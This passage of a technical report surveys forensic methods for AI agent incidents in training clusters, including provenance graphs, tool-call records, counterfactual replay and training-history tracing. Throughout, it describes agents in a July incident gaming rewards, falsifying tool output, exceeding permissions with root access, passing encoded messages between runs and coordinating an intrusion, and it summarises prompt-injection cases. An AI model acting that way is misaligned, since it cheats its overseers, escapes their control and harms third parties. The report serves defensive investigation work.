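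Real machines were much less predictable than DARPA's. In the E3 data, over 96% of processes had less than 20% unfamiliar activity. On a real machine, this was true of only about 65% of processes, and about 20% of processes had only unfamiliar activity. On one machine whose activity changed every day, three of the five detectors had false-alarm rates above 23% when there was no attack. Intruders who adapt to a learned detector can make its results even worse.

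### Reconstructing an attack after an alert

An investigator who already has an alert has an easier task than a detector, because the search starts from a known process or file and covers only what is connected to it. The billion unrelated events therefore matter much less. Provenance graphs may still be good evidence even when detection scores are poor, but far fewer studies measure the quality of reconstruction than of detection.

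Bilot and Pasquier report that Orthrus's tracing step found additional attack nodes and kept false alarms low, so tracing from a few good alerts can recover some of what the detector missed.

Provenance analysis is difficult to test properly because some attack labels come from tracing. In the labels Guerra and colleagues use, a process counts as part of an attack if it lies on both a forward trace from the attack's causes and a backward trace from its final effects. A tracer that uses the same rules would match these labels even where the rules are wrong. The labels can also leave out failed attempts, though an investigator may need them to work out what an intruder was trying to do.

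Other researchers judge the final report of an attack. *OCR-APT* (2025) has a language model write the report and compares it with the attackers' own account. This tests whether the report gets the story right, but it cannot test every link because the E3 accounts do not identify every process and file involved. *Benchmarking and Exploring the Capabilities of LLMs for Attack Investigations* (2026) includes 26 scenarios from OpTC, ten of which contain no attack. These ten are useful because investigators also have to recognise false alerts.

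### What carries over to a training cluster

Wang, Bu and colleagues explain that detectors of this kind usually assume a clean starting system, an outside attacker and reliable logs. But an agent in training is already inside the system with permission to run commands, and it may have root access in its sandbox.

Unfamiliar programs are also normal there. The simple rule that did so well on DARPA's data would flag every script an agent writes but miss an agent that misuses a familiar tool, as OpenAI's agents did when they left messages in the package store. Grouping alarms by program would help less than it did for Xiao and colleagues, because many agents do most of their work through the same few programs, such as a shell and Python.

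Sandboxes are too short-lived to have their own baselines, so a detector would have to learn from other sandboxes. Xiao and colleagues tested this kind of transfer between machines using AUC, the probability that a detector ranks a malicious node above a benign one. The average AUC fell from 0.87 to 0.60 when they trained the detectors on a different Windows machine, and to 0.49, about as good as guessing, when they trained them on Linux data. The drop might be smaller for sandboxes that share a disk image, because they are more alike than these machines were, but agents given different tasks will still behave very differently.

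Normal activity may not be harmless either. Apart from messages, most of what METR sampled in OpenAI's package store came from agents cheating on security tasks, so a detector trained on that store would have learned that cheating was normal. Xiao and colleagues studied a real case in which an intruder was already present during the detectors' training. Four of the five detectors found at most a quarter of the malicious nodes. The fifth, NodLink, found nearly all the malicious processes because they were a small minority, whereas misbehaviour was the majority in OpenAI's store.

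Monitoring the shared services is more promising. A package store or control plane runs for months and has a limited set of legitimate administrative actions, so a few fixed HOLMES-style rules could flag events that no task requires, such as an agent creating an administrator account. Two of OpenAI's most useful alerts, for the port sweep on June 27 and the identity requests on July 19, were for this kind of activity.

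In training, unlike at an ordinary company, several runs often attempt the same task from the same disk image, so a lab could also look for the run that contacted a service or opened a file that the others did not. This would work best early in training, while only a few agents misbehave, because once most agents in a group have learned the same trick, the honest one would be the outlier.

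## Linking system events to what agents read, wrote and reasoned

Suppose one run connects to an outside address and other runs of the same task do not. A provenance graph can show which process opened the connection and which files that process had read, but not whether a sentence in one of those files led the agent to connect.

The kernel handles the sentence as bytes that a process reads and sends to the model server. More bytes come back, and a shell starts. The kernel would log the same events if the agent had ignored the sentence and picked the command for another reason. Sardianos and colleagues call this a mismatch of abstraction rather than of coverage, so adding kernel sensors would not fix it. *Cryptographically Secure Agent-to-Agent Communication in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) similarly notes that an alert about a suspicious system event does not show whether a legitimate request,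 a hostile prompt or a model's mistake led to the event.

Transcripts may contain the sentence, the reasoning and the command, but if the command is "bash get.sh", they do not show which files the script opened or where it connected. They record only the script's output, and OpenAI's agents showed in July that such output could be false.

### A record of one tool call

The most reliable way to link system events to agent records is to give each run, model response, tool call, process and message an identifier, and to have every layer log the identifiers it receives. The trainer issues the run identifier. The model server adds the checkpoint and a response identifier to each reply. The agent program numbers the tool call and sends the number and the command to the program that runs commands in the sandbox. That program can start each command in its own Linux control group, which child processes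 join automatically, and a kernel sensor can then log the group with every event.

In the invented example below, run 17 leaves a file called *note.txt* in a shared package store, saying that a missing library is available at an outside address. Run 42 reads the note at step 30, writes the address into a script, and executes the script at step 32. A useful record of that last tool call would look like this:

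| Field | Value | Who writes it |
|---|---|---|
| Run | run-42 | Trainer |
| Model version | checkpoint-1800 | Model server |
| Model response | resp-42-32 | Model server |
| Context | Digest of the exact text sent to the model, with a list of its parts | Proxy between agent and model |
| Tool call | call-42-32 | Agent program |
| Command | bash get.sh | Agent program and command runner |
| Start and end | 14:02:07.120 to 14:02:09.480 | Command runner |
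| Sandbox | sandbox-9 | Control plane |
| Control group and first process | group-32, process 5120 | Kernel sensor |
| Exit status | 0 (success) | Command runner |
| Output | Digest, with the full text stored separately | Agent program and command runner |

An investigator could then follow the note to the connection:

1. The store's log shows that run 17 wrote *note.txt* and that run 42 downloaded it.
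2. The proxy's copy of the context shows that the note's text was in front of the model before step 31.
3. The reasoning at step 31 mentions the missing library and the address.
4. The transcript shows the agent writing *get.sh* at step 31 and running it in call-42-32.
5. The kernel log shows that process 5120 started a download program, which connected to the address.

Software can establish every step in this chain by matching identifiers, except the step from the note to the model's decision. The note was in the context and the agent mentioned its contents in its reasoning, but the agent might have found the same address elsewhere or been about to try it anyway.

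A gateway outside the sandbox should add the run identifier to each request, because an agent that adds the identifier itself can use another agent's. If two copies of the output differ, something changed it on the way. But a false output that arises inside the sandbox would appear in both copies, so the investigator would have to check it against kernel events.

*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) proves that if a rule depends on a field that none of the relevant records contains, nobody can tell from those records whether the agent complied, however many events they cover. For example, a log without a field for approvals cannot show whether an agent had permission to connect. The paper also calls for records of retries and blocked attempts, because otherwise an email that an agent reworded to get past a check would look like one that passed the first time.

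### A common vocabulary

Labs can take some of these field names from OpenTelemetry, an open standard for monitoring software. It represents each operation as a span, a record with a start and an end. Its *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* define fields for the agent, the conversation, the model requested, the model that answered and the response. Under these conventions, a fine-tuned model should have a more specific name than its base model, so a lab could include the checkpoint number in that name.

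However, the conventions make the system instructions and the messages sent to the model "opt-in", so a default installation may record that an agent called a model without recording what the agent had read. A lab that adopts the standard for investigations would need to turn these fields on.

The conventions are also still changing. Greptime (2026), a database company, lists changes in every release from 1.37 to 1.41, including new fields for tool calls and a count of reasoning tokens. OpenTelemetry's *Generative AI semantic conventions* page now just redirects to a separate repository, which the software company TrueFoundry describes as still in development. A lab that keeps records for a long time should therefore store the conventions' version number with them, or its analysts may later misread the fields.

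### Joining records without shared identifiers

Many existing systems do not pass identifiers between layers, so researchers have tried to infer the links. Zheng, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *AgentSight*, do this with eBPF. One set of probes reads the agent's traffic with its model inside the encryption library, where the text is still readable. Another logs processes, files and connections in the kernel. AgentSight then connects a model response to a system event using three clues:

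- The process descends from the agent's own process.
- The event follows the response within a window of 100 to 500 milliseconds.
- A filename, address or command from the response appears in the arguments of the system call.

In one test, a coding agent followed an instruction hidden in a web page and sent the machine's list of user accounts to an outside server. AgentSight reduced the trace from 521 events to 37, and a second model recognised the attack from those 37. The tool slowed three coding tasks by an average of 2.9%. Zheng and colleagues present case studies and do not measure how often the inferred links are correct.

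The clues would be weaker in a training cluster. Agent programs often run outside the sandbox, so the commands are not descendants of the agent's process. Dozens of sandboxes on one host may also start commands within the same half-second. In the example above, the response at step 32 contains only "bash get.sh", so matching its text would not find the outside address. But a lab runs its own model servers, so it can record the text there without intercepting encrypted traffic.

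*Abstracting and Tracking Semantic Flow among Agents for Threat Detection*, by Wei, Shen and colleagues, describes MAScope, a system that puts agents in the same graph as processes, files and network addresses. MAScope aligns agent records with kernel events by time and by shared details such as process numbers and file paths. In the paper's single example, a web agent downloads a document, a second agent reads it and edits a script, and a third runs the script, which sends a private key to an outside server. Each step looks like ordinary work, but the joined graph connects the document to the stolen key. Wei and colleagues give no measured results.

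Some of the same researchers have tested AScope, a fuller system of the same kind. Cai, Wei and colleagues (2026) built ten attack scenarios for *Cross-Layer Semantic Flow Reconstruction for Attack Detection in Agentic Systems*, each with about 2,000 log entries, and marked the malicious nodes and paths by hand.

| | Marked by hand | Found | False alarms | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
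| Nodes | 72 | 55 | 2 | 96.5% | 76.4% | 85.3% |
| Complete paths | 23 | 13 | 3 | 81.3% | 56.5% | 66.7% |

Most of AScope's performance came from the joined graph. When the same model applied the same rules to the raw logs, its F1 score for nodes was only 21.9%. The result for paths matters more to an investigator, because a path shows how one event led to another. AScope missed ten of the 23 paths, although some of these misses are less serious because it sometimes merged paths that shared nodes. The sample is small, and the researchers designed the attacks themselves.

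AScope did less well without kernel events. On 645 transcripts from AgentDojo, a public test of attacks on agents, AScope and a simpler checker each caught 284 of 288 successful attacks, but AScope raised 81 false alarms and the simpler checker 35. Cai and colleagues suggest that system records would help separate attacks that worked from attacks that an agent merely read about. This is plausible, but AgentDojo has no system records to test it with.

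Links are often missing inside a single transcript too. Wu, Castelo and colleagues (2026), in *AgentTrails*, point out that transcripts list tool calls in order but rarely show which earlier output a call used. Their program adds a link from output *j* to call *i* if

*K*(*j*) ∩ refs(*i*) ≠ ∅ and *j* < *i*,

where *K*(*j*) is the set of names that identify the output, such as its filename or web address, and refs(*i*) is the set of names in the call's arguments. In other words, the call must mention something that an earlier call produced. Weaker matches, such as shared search terms, go into a list of candidates, and a language model may suggest corrections.

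AgentTrails keeps exact links, candidate links and the model's corrections separate, which would also suit incident investigations. METR's database of messages, by comparison, relied on one model's judgement of what an agent had read and acted on. Wu and colleagues have marked 234 true links in ten transcripts by hand to test their method but have not yet published full results.

### What an ordinary agent leaves on disk

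*Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems* (Gruber and Hilgert, 2026) examines how much an investigator can recover from an agent not designed for forensics. The study used OpenClaw, a popular open-source personal assistant that can run commands, manage files and send messages. Gruber and Hilgert installed it on a virtual machine, copied the disk before and after each action, and compared the copies to see which files had changed.

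The transcripts were the richest source. OpenClaw gives each tool call an identifier and repeats it in the result, which can also include the exit status and duration. A separate log records the start and end of each tool call with the same identifier and the run's identifier. An investigator can compare the two, and a call that appears in the log but not in the transcript may be a sign of tampering. OpenClaw deletes log files after 24 hours, so the investigator has to compare them quickly. Deleted transcripts last longer because OpenClaw only renames them.

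The main gap was the context, because OpenClaw does not save the text it sends to the model. An investigator has to rebuild it from the agent's instructions, its memory files and the conversation. Gruber and Hilgert recovered some earlier versions of those files from the agent's read and write calls, but this method misses any change that a person made directly. OpenClaw also replaces part of a long conversation with a summary. A lab could avoid these problems by saving each request at a proxy, as in the invented record above.

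Repeating a request did not establish what OpenClaw had done the first time. When Gruber and Hilgert asked it for a reminder, it sometimes created a scheduled job and sometimes edited a file of recurring tasks. So if an investigator repeats a request and gets different files, that does not prove the original record is false.

### Checking the agent's account against other records

*Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents* (Vispute and Kadam, 2026) describes the Agent Execution Record, a format the two developed at Oracle. At each step, the agent records why it is acting, what it concludes from the result and how that changes its plan. In the paper's example, an agent investigating a database failure checks several servers, finds that one is not accepting connections, and revises its plan to examine that server. The record links the new plan to the step that prompted it.

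Vispute and Kadam argue that investigators can't reliably work out later why an agent took an action. The commands and results would be identical if one agent ran a check because it was working through a list and another ran it because it recognised an error code.

Because the agent might misreport its actions, three recorders capture them independently. One sits between the agent and its tools, one logs shell commands, and one watches for changes to files. After the run, a program compares their logs with the agent's account and scores the account from 0 to 1. The comparison can reveal actions that the agent hid or invented, as well as simple mistakes. For instance, one agent reported searching a data centre region in Montreal when its request had named Ashburn.

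The score covers only what the agent did, not its reasons. Vispute and Kadam have published a plan for evaluating the system but no results. The design relies on the agent being unable to change the recorders or their files, but an agent with root access in the same container might be able to. The shell recorder also would not show what a Python program does after it starts.

Nian and colleagues bring together measurements from three other projects. The most relevant is Aegis, which intercepts each tool call before it runs, checks it against a policy and records the arguments, output, time and decision. It added a median of 8.3 milliseconds per call, and no more than 23.1 milliseconds to 99% of calls. A model usually takes at least a second to respond, so detailed records of tool calls need not slow agents much. Aegis also blocked all 48 attacks in a prepared set and wrongly flagged 1.2%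 of 500 harmless calls. However, it often records which agent made a call but not who delegated the task.

Another project studied how investigators can tell which agent wrote what when the logs are gone. Its method hides a statistical signal in the text each agent generates, which someone with the right key can later use to identify the agent behind each part. In teams of four to six agents, it attributed 82–87% of tokens to the correct agent. The method might have helped trace messages on OpenAI's message board, where agents chose their own names, but nobody has shown that it works for hundreds of agents or for short, encoded messages.

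The third project found 617 security weaknesses in six well-known open-source agent projects, 269 of them critical. Nian and colleagues take this as a sign that public agent software is not ready for auditing. The evidence is indirect, because the scan looked for insecure code and did not measure what the projects log.

None of the tests described here included an agent that tried to disable or deceive the recorder. The attacks on Aegis and AScope were mostly attempts to misuse tools or steal data. In the hidden-signal project, the researchers, not an agent, removed names and redacted text. OpenAI's agents falsified tool output in July, so a lab can't assume that the accuracy in these tests would hold in a similar incident. Wang and colleagues found similar gaps when they surveyed 71 works on agent records. Few of the works reported any protection against tampering, and no benchmark they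 catalogued tested the complete chain of provenance.

### Dividing the prompt by source

Even a complete record leaves an investigator with many possible causes, because a model can draw on anything in its context. HANSARD, the design by Sardianos and colleagues, addresses this by recording where each part of the context came from. It places recorders at five points, where an agent:

- calls a model
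- calls a tool
- sends a message to another agent
- writes to memory
- delegates a task

The recorders run outside the agents' control, and each recorder numbers and hashes its entries to reveal any that are missing or altered. The recorders also divide an agent's context into segments by source, so the task instructions, a web page and a note from another agent would each be one segment. They label each segment with its source when the text arrives, and the agent can't change the label later.

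This makes the list of possible causes much shorter. Suppose each step of a run adds one segment of 500 tokens and the context keeps everything. The action at step *k* then has *k* segments as possible causes, and over 200 steps there are

1 + 2 + … + 200 = 20,100

possible links between segments and actions. Counting every token separately would give about ten million. The number still grows with the square of the run's length, however, so dividing the context limits dependency explosion without ending it.

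HANSARD works in stages to remove unlikely links between segments and actions. It first looks for similar words or meanings in the two. If investigators have access to the model's internals, they can also estimate how strongly the model drew on each segment. Finally, they can remove a segment, run the model again and see whether the action changes. Sardianos and colleagues use the first two stages only to decide which segments to test, and accept only the third as evidence that a segment caused the action.

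Filtering by similarity is risky when agents encode their messages, as those in the July attack did, because an encoded instruction may share no words with the action it prompts. Summaries also make sources harder to trace. If an agent program replaces 50 segments with one summary, the summary has to carry all 50 labels, and an investigator can no longer tell from the labels which source mattered.

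The July message boards would also have tested HANSARD's coverage, because agents wrote their messages as directory names in a package store. A recorder for messages between agents would probably have missed these, but the tool-call recorder could still have captured the command that created a directory and the listing that another agent received. If that listing had been labelled "package store", an investigator would at least have known where to look for the author.

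Sardianos and colleagues acknowledge that HANSARD cannot detect activity through a channel it doesn't monitor. They describe it as an architecture, not a system, and report no experiments, so it is not yet clear how well it would work or whether its overhead would be acceptable on a busy cluster.

### How far to trust an agent's reasoning

METR concluded from the agents' chain of thought that the July attack had a different motive from the one Hugging Face had inferred from commands alone. Chain of thought can also reveal a plan that the agent never carried out and that left no trace in the system logs.

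Vispute and Kadam defend this kind of evidence despite its faults. They compare it to a doctor's case notes, which are also self-reported but still essential for later review. Investigators can also check some of it against tool records. If an agent writes that it will rule out a network fault, the records should show a network test.

However, an agent's stated reasoning may not reflect what caused its actions. Gruber and Hilgert cite two 2025 studies, one by Anthropic, which found that reasoning models often fail to mention the cues that shaped their answers. Vispute and Kadam themselves warn that an agent may invent a sensible explanation after making its choice, or fill in the required fields with empty phrases. Sardianos and colleagues add that reasoning becomes less informative when training pressures a model to satisfy a monitor. HANSARD therefore stores the agent's explanation but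 never uses it as a causal link.

Investigators may not have the original reasoning. Gruber and Hilgert found that some providers return only a summary or an encrypted version, so the transcript contains only what the provider chose to return. They still found the summaries from Gemini 2.5 Flash insightful. OpenAI could give METR the full reasoning because it ran the models itself, but a company that rents a model may not be able to provide it.

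The two positions are easier to reconcile if mentions and omissions are considered separately. Suppose a message on a shared board influenced some runs and not others. Let *m* be the chance that an influenced agent mentions the message in its reasoning, and *f* the chance that an uninfluenced agent mentions it as if it had mattered. A mention multiplies the odds that the message influenced the run by *m*/*f*, and the absence of a mention multiplies them by (1 − *m*)/(1 − *f*).

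If *m* is 40%, *f* is 5% and the odds start out even, a mention raises the probability of influence from 50% to 89%, while silence lowers it only to 39%. These rates are invented, and the real ones will vary between models and tasks. But if agents often omit their real reasons and seldom make up false ones, a mention is fairly strong evidence of influence and silence is only weak evidence against it. At these rates, an investigator who searched the reasoning for mentions of the message would find only four in ten of the influenced runs, and should not assume that the message had no influence on the others.

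The timing and detail of a mention also affect its weight. A plan that the agent wrote before acting, and that matches the later kernel events, is better evidence than an explanation it gave afterwards. If the agent's reasoning contains an address that appeared only in another agent's note, it almost certainly read the note, whatever its motive. Claims of innocent purpose deserve the least weight. In July, for example, one agent labelled malicious code as routine diagnostics.

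A lab is better off keeping the agent's original reasoning as well as any structured explanation. Vispute and Kadam note that asking for a reason at every step may produce more words without more insight, and the agent may also write those reasons with a reader in mind. The lab should also record whether training ever rewarded or penalised the reasoning text, because an investigator would have less reason to trust the reasoning of a model that had learned to leave some thoughts out.

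## Finding causes: replay, shared responsibility and training history

In the earlier example, the records could not show whether run 42 would have connected to the outside address without run 17's note. An investigator looking for causes has three separate questions to answer:

- Which event led to the harm? Perhaps run 42 would have found the address anyway.
- Which agents made a difference? If run 17 had left no note, another run might have left the same one.
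- What in training made the behaviour likely? Something gave the model a tendency to leave such notes, or to act on them.

Rerunning the episode with one thing changed can help identify the events and agents that mattered. Explaining why the agents tend to behave as they did requires older records and, eventually, new training runs.

### Why a transcript cannot settle the matter

Researchers usually explain an agent's failure by having a person or a model read the finished transcript and name what went wrong. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (Pakhomov and Nijkamp, 2026) argues that this method cannot distinguish a cause from something that merely accompanied the failure. It cites a study that sorted failures into 14 types and found that one type, poor checking of results, was also common in successful runs.

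Counts can mislead in the same way. Pakhomov and Nijkamp looked at ActBench, a safety test in which attackers hide instructions in material that agents read. Service responses carried 84.9% of the successful attacks, but they also carried the attack in 84.6% of the tasks that the researchers could classify. After adjustment, the odds of success were 1.15 times as high for service responses as for local files, with a plausible range from 0.63 to 2.02, so the data do not show that either is more dangerous.

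### Rerunning the episode

Counterfactual replay tests a suspected cause by removing it:

1. Restore the agents, their sandboxes and the shared services to the moment before the action in question.
2. Remove the action.
3. Let the agents continue, and repeat this many times.
4. Compare how often harm follows with how often it follows when nothing has been removed.

Sardianos and colleagues specify that the other agents should see nothing where the action would have been. An error message could itself change what they do.

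If harm follows in 95 of 100 unchanged reruns and in 35 of 100 without the note, the note raised the probability of harm by 60 percentage points. Small samples leave a lot of doubt. Even if harm follows in all 20 reruns without the note, removing it could still have had a 17% chance of preventing the harm.

*Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) applies the idea to single steps. In its example, a customer-service agent reads a message with a hidden instruction to issue a refund. The agent looks up the order, decides to refund it, calls the refund tool and writes a polite confirmation. The agent made the decision one step before the tool call that a reader might blame. Shah's program keeps all steps before a chosen point, has the same model choose again at that point, and lets the run continue from there.

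Choosing again at an early step also changes everything after it, so even an irrelevant early step can appear to matter. Shah therefore looks for the last step at which a new choice still has a statistically significant effect on the outcome, after which the agent is committed.

This rule names only one step, but sometimes two steps cause harm together. Suppose harm occurs only if both go wrong, and each goes wrong 30% of the time when the model chooses again. Letting the model choose again at the earlier step also changes the later one, which cuts the probability of harm from 100% to 9%. Letting it choose again only at the later step cuts the probability to 30%. These reductions, 0.91 and 0.70, add up to more than the total possible reduction of 0.91. The Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing credit, averages each step's contribution over every order in which the steps could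 be held fixed, and gives each step 0.455. On a simulated case with the same total, Shah's program estimated 0.44 and 0.45. Shah checked the method only against simulations with known causes, and the demonstrations use imitation tools without real side effects.

An investigator can also change what an agent read. Pakhomov and Nijkamp list four ways to do this: repair an error in the agent's history, attribute the same text to a different source, substitute neutral text of equal length, or insert an error. Changing the source would be particularly useful for the July attack, since it could show whether agents followed a request because it came from another agent. In one experiment they cite, models became 23 to 93 percentage points more likely to correct a false claim openly when researchers moved it from the model's own reasoning into a message from a user, a tool or memory.

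Editing the history does not undo what the agent has already done. If an investigator deletes the note from run 42's context but leaves the script the agent wrote because of it on disk, the rerun measures only the effect of still having the note in context. To measure the note's full effect, the investigator has to start the rerun from a point before the agent read it.

### What to store, and why exact replay can fail

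Sardianos and colleagues propose storing the model version, the random seed and sampling settings, and every tool response. A lab also needs the exact context and snapshots of the sandbox and of any shared service the agents could change.

A rerun can use stored tool responses instead of contacting outside systems, but only while the agents make the same requests as before. If the investigator removes an action, an agent may request a page that wasn't requested in the original run and so has no stored response. The lab then needs a working copy of the service. For the July attack, it would need a copy of the package store, a stand-in for Hugging Face's servers, and permission to unlock the main model's weights.

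The model may also answer differently during a replay. Temperature controls the randomness in choosing each word, and at zero a model should always choose the most probable one. Shah explains that hosted models still vary at this setting because servers process requests in batches of different sizes, which changes the rounding in the calculations. One different word can change the rest of a run. A model run locally, with a fixed seed and one request at a time, did replay exactly. Providers may also change a hosted model without notice, and Sardianos and colleagues advise against any causal claim if the original version is no longer available.

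A sandbox restored from a snapshot can behave differently from the original run without anyone noticing. Pakhomov and Nijkamp took snapshots at 24 points in a test environment whose tools sometimes failed at random, using a fixed program in place of a model. Copies restored from the same snapshot always matched one another, but they differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 cases when the tool failure rate was 5%, and in 20 when it was 20%. The snapshots had not recorded how far the random number generator had advanced, and adding that position removed every difference. A lab should therefore compare a replay with the original run, not just with another replay. It should also compare the individual steps, because the final grades matched in every case and checking them alone would have missed the problem.

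An investigator can learn how often harm follows without exact replay, but the reruns must produce the same range of outcomes as the original conditions. Pakhomov and Nijkamp want researchers to measure and report how well the outcomes match before they interpret any result. This is difficult for a real incident, which happened only once. If harm follows in just three of 100 unchanged reruns, the incident may have been a fluke, or the reruns may lack something that mattered.

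### When many agents share responsibility

Investigators have to know who did what before they can work out whose actions mattered. Nian, Cao and colleagues (2026) make this point about the hidden text signals described earlier in *When Only the Final Text Survives*. Their method assumes that agents honestly apply their own signals, which limits its use against agents that impersonate one another.

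Even with every action attributed, removing agents one at a time can suggest that nobody was responsible. If any of three agents would have opened a connection, removing one makes no difference, because another will do it. Sardianos and colleagues call the deliberate use of this effect attribution laundering. To reveal it, they compare the effect of removing all the agents with the sum of the effects of removing each one:

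ρ = [*v*(all) − Σ*v*(each)] / *v*(all),

where *v* is the fall in the probability of harm. They call ρ the synergy residual, and it applies only when *v*(all) is above zero.

| Case | Effect of removing each agent | Effect of removing all | ρ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three interchangeable agents | 0, 0, 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Three indispensable agents in sequence | 1, 1, 1 | 1 | −2 |
| One indispensable agent and two replaceable helpers | 1, 0, 0 | 1 | 0 |

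In the sequence, one agent might steal a password, another write a script that uses it, and a third run the script. Removing any one of them prevents the harm, so ρ = (1 − 3)/1 = −2. The Shapley value gives each agent one third both here and in the interchangeable case, so ρ distinguishes two cases that have the same Shapley values.

The same value of ρ can have several explanations. For example, ρ is also 0 when one agent acts alone and two others do nothing, so an investigator should report the individual effects alongside it. Sardianos and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has studied how ρ behaves in mixed cases. They also warn that ordinary backup systems can look like laundering because they are redundant by design.

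When a group is large, very small individual effects can change ρ a lot. Suppose removing all of the roughly 700 agents in the Hugging Face attack would certainly have prevented it. If removing any one agent had no effect, ρ would be 1. If it lowered the probability of harm by 0.1 percentage points, the individual effects would add up to 0.7 and ρ would be 0.3. Measuring effects that small would take thousands of reruns for each agent.

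Pinning can show that a replaceable agent was still a cause. The investigator removes one agent and makes chosen others do exactly what they did originally. Suppose agent A opened the connection, while B and C were ready to open it but held back because A already had. If the investigator removes only A, B steps in and A's effect is 0. If the investigator also pins B and C so that they hold back again, nobody opens the connection and A's effect is 1. A therefore counts as a cause under the modified Halpern–Pearl definition, a formal account of what it means for one event to cause another. The definition allows pinning only to actual behaviour, so an investigator cannot blame A by inventing a different history for B. Sardianos and colleagues would also report how many agents had to be pinned, which is two in this example.

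Pinning gives a different result if all three agents opened connections at once and any one connection was enough to cause the harm. If B and C are held to their real actions, the harm still occurs, so removing A still has no effect. Under the definition, the three actions together are then the cause, and an investigator has to remove all three to find it.

Sardianos and colleagues say that the reruns use most of the resources, rather than the mathematical search for agents to pin. But in a group of 700, there are 244,650 ways to pin one or two of the others, and testing each 20 times would take nearly five million reruns for a single suspect. A sensible shortcut is to remove the suspect, see which agents take its place, and pin those first. If the search finds nothing, investigators should report how far it went and not declare the agent innocent.

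In the July attack, the effect of removing an agent would probably depend on when it was removed. METR estimates that the coordinator whose instructions reached nine of the 30 sampled runs sent about 20% of all assignments on the board on July 9 but only about 5% by July 11, when other coordinators were more active. Removing it might have changed a great deal at the start but little by the day of the intrusion. It also appointed recruiters, which persuaded other agents to risk their own tasks for the group, so some of its influence came through agents it never addressed directly.

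### How well models find the failing step

Replaying every step is impractical, so investigators need a shortlist. Researchers have tested whether models can supply one by reading transcripts. The 2025 benchmark Who&When contains 184 failed runs, each labelled with the responsible agent and the step where it made the decisive mistake. According to Shah, the best method in the original study identified the right step only about 14% of the time.

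*A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) defines the two usual scores: step accuracy, the probability of identifying the exact step, and agent accuracy, the probability of identifying the agent that took it. Because an agent may act many times, a model can identify the right agent but the wrong step, and a method that improves one score may not improve the other.

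Training can make a model better at finding the causes of failures. *AgenTracer* describes a small model trained on failures whose causes researchers had established by replay or by inserting faults. The model beat much larger commercial models on the Who&When benchmark by up to 18%.

Better records also help in finding causes. In *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected 220 failures and varied the information they gave a model to find the cause of each. In the table, "inputs" are the instructions and messages each agent received.

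| What the model could use | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|
| Agents' outputs only | 54% | 17% |
| Everything except inputs | 56% | 19% |
| The complete record | 66% | 30% |
| The complete record, plus reruns | 67% | 33% |

Most of the improvement came from the inputs, which is a good reason to save the exact text sent to a model. With reruns, the model found the right step in only about six more of the 220 failures, so this experiment is weak evidence that reruns help. The model also had the correct answer to each task. Without it, step accuracy fell to 26% with the complete record and 28% with reruns. Chen and colleagues tested models such as Claude 4.5 Sonnet, and newer ones may do better.

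Perfect scores may be impossible because people also disagree about the decisive step. Before discussing difficult cases, Chen and colleagues' experts had agreement scores of 0.72 for the agent and 0.64 for the step, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. Definitions of the decisive step also differ. If one agent invents a fact and a fact-checking agent misses it, then under Who&When's definition, the decisive step is the invention. Chen and colleagues choose the missed check because the system could still have recovered until then.

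Researchers can label the cause of a failure with more certainty if they insert the error themselves. *Who&When Pro* replayed the beginnings of successful runs exactly and then inserted errors, which produced 12,326 failed runs with known causes. But inserted errors may be easier or harder to find than an agent's own.

In *ReCast*, Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined the internal states of the model that reads the transcript. They found that these states differed little between the steps that caused a failure and other steps, so they trained a separate program to make the difference clearer.

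Incidents are much longer than the runs in these benchmarks. According to *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026), one part of Who&When has at most ten turns per run, while the other averages 52 and reaches 130. Many of METR's transcripts ran to millions of tokens. The benchmarks also mostly contain failed tasks, whereas an incident investigator wants to explain a harmful act that may have helped the agent succeed. *Long-Horizon Agent Trajectory Attribution* (2026) is closer to this case because its 1,351 runs include unsafe actions. But in one set of 114, the main cause was on average about four entries before the behaviour being explained. In OpenAI's case, a relevant cause could lie weeks earlier, in another run.

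At these accuracies, a model's answer is a reasonable lead but poor evidence. Sardianos and colleagues would treat any account based on a transcript alone as a hypothesis. They would allow a claim of causation only with replay results and a stated margin of error, and would name a responsible person or company only if records from recorders in separate organisations matched.

### Tracing a habit back through training

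Replay holds the model fixed, so it cannot explain why the model tended to behave as it did. For that, an investigator has to follow a chain of records from a training task to the weights of the model that later acted:

| Stage | What to record |
|---|---|
| Task and environment | Task text and version, disk image, tools, network rights and known faults |
| Run | Transcript, with the checkpoint that produced each step |
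| Grader output | Grader version, verdict and test conditions |
| Reward | Each part of the score, and the rewards of all runs in the group |
| Weight update | The runs in the batch, their advantages, and any runs left out |
| Checkpoint | Digest of the weights, the previous checkpoint and the updates in between |

Each record needs the identifier of the one before it. An investigator can then start with the checkpoint that acted in July, list the updates that produced it, and look for runs that earned a reward in a similar way. Without batch lists, the investigator couldn't tell which of those runs were used in an update, and only those could have changed the weights directly.

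The provenance chain also has to extend to later models. OpenAI reported that it had shut down the family of models behind the July attack by July 23, but on July 29 it identified and shut down another checkpoint from the same family that was still in light use. It had also stopped training and running models derived from the main one. Behaviors can also spread without copied weights if one model's outputs become another's training data. METR's investigation did not cover whether that had happened.

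### What OpenAI found in its past training runs

When OpenAI reviewed millions of past runs after the attack, it found that several kinds of misbehaviour had increased during training runs that contributed to the main model:

- Cheating became more common. It mostly consisted of finding answers on public websites or in a project's version history.
- Agents increasingly probed and exploited the infrastructure around them, especially when tools or internet access did not work as expected.
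- Unauthorised communication stayed at about the same rate overall, but serious cases, such as sharing data with other agents, rose sharply.

OpenAI also describes individual runs in which such behaviour earned a reward. One agent had to recreate a software library and could test it only by comparing outputs with a hidden original. It found a way into the environment that held the original, copied the program and received a positive reward. Another had to give a social media post a particular time, although the site offered no way to set one. It discovered that its browser had root privileges, used them to change the time and also received a reward.

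Communication seems to have begun less deliberately. Agents left notes in shared services as a form of memory or to test a system, and other agents found the notes and inferred that they were not alone. OpenAI believes that the agents had learned to value collaboration by training with an official collaboration tool, and then tried to collaborate where the tool was unavailable.

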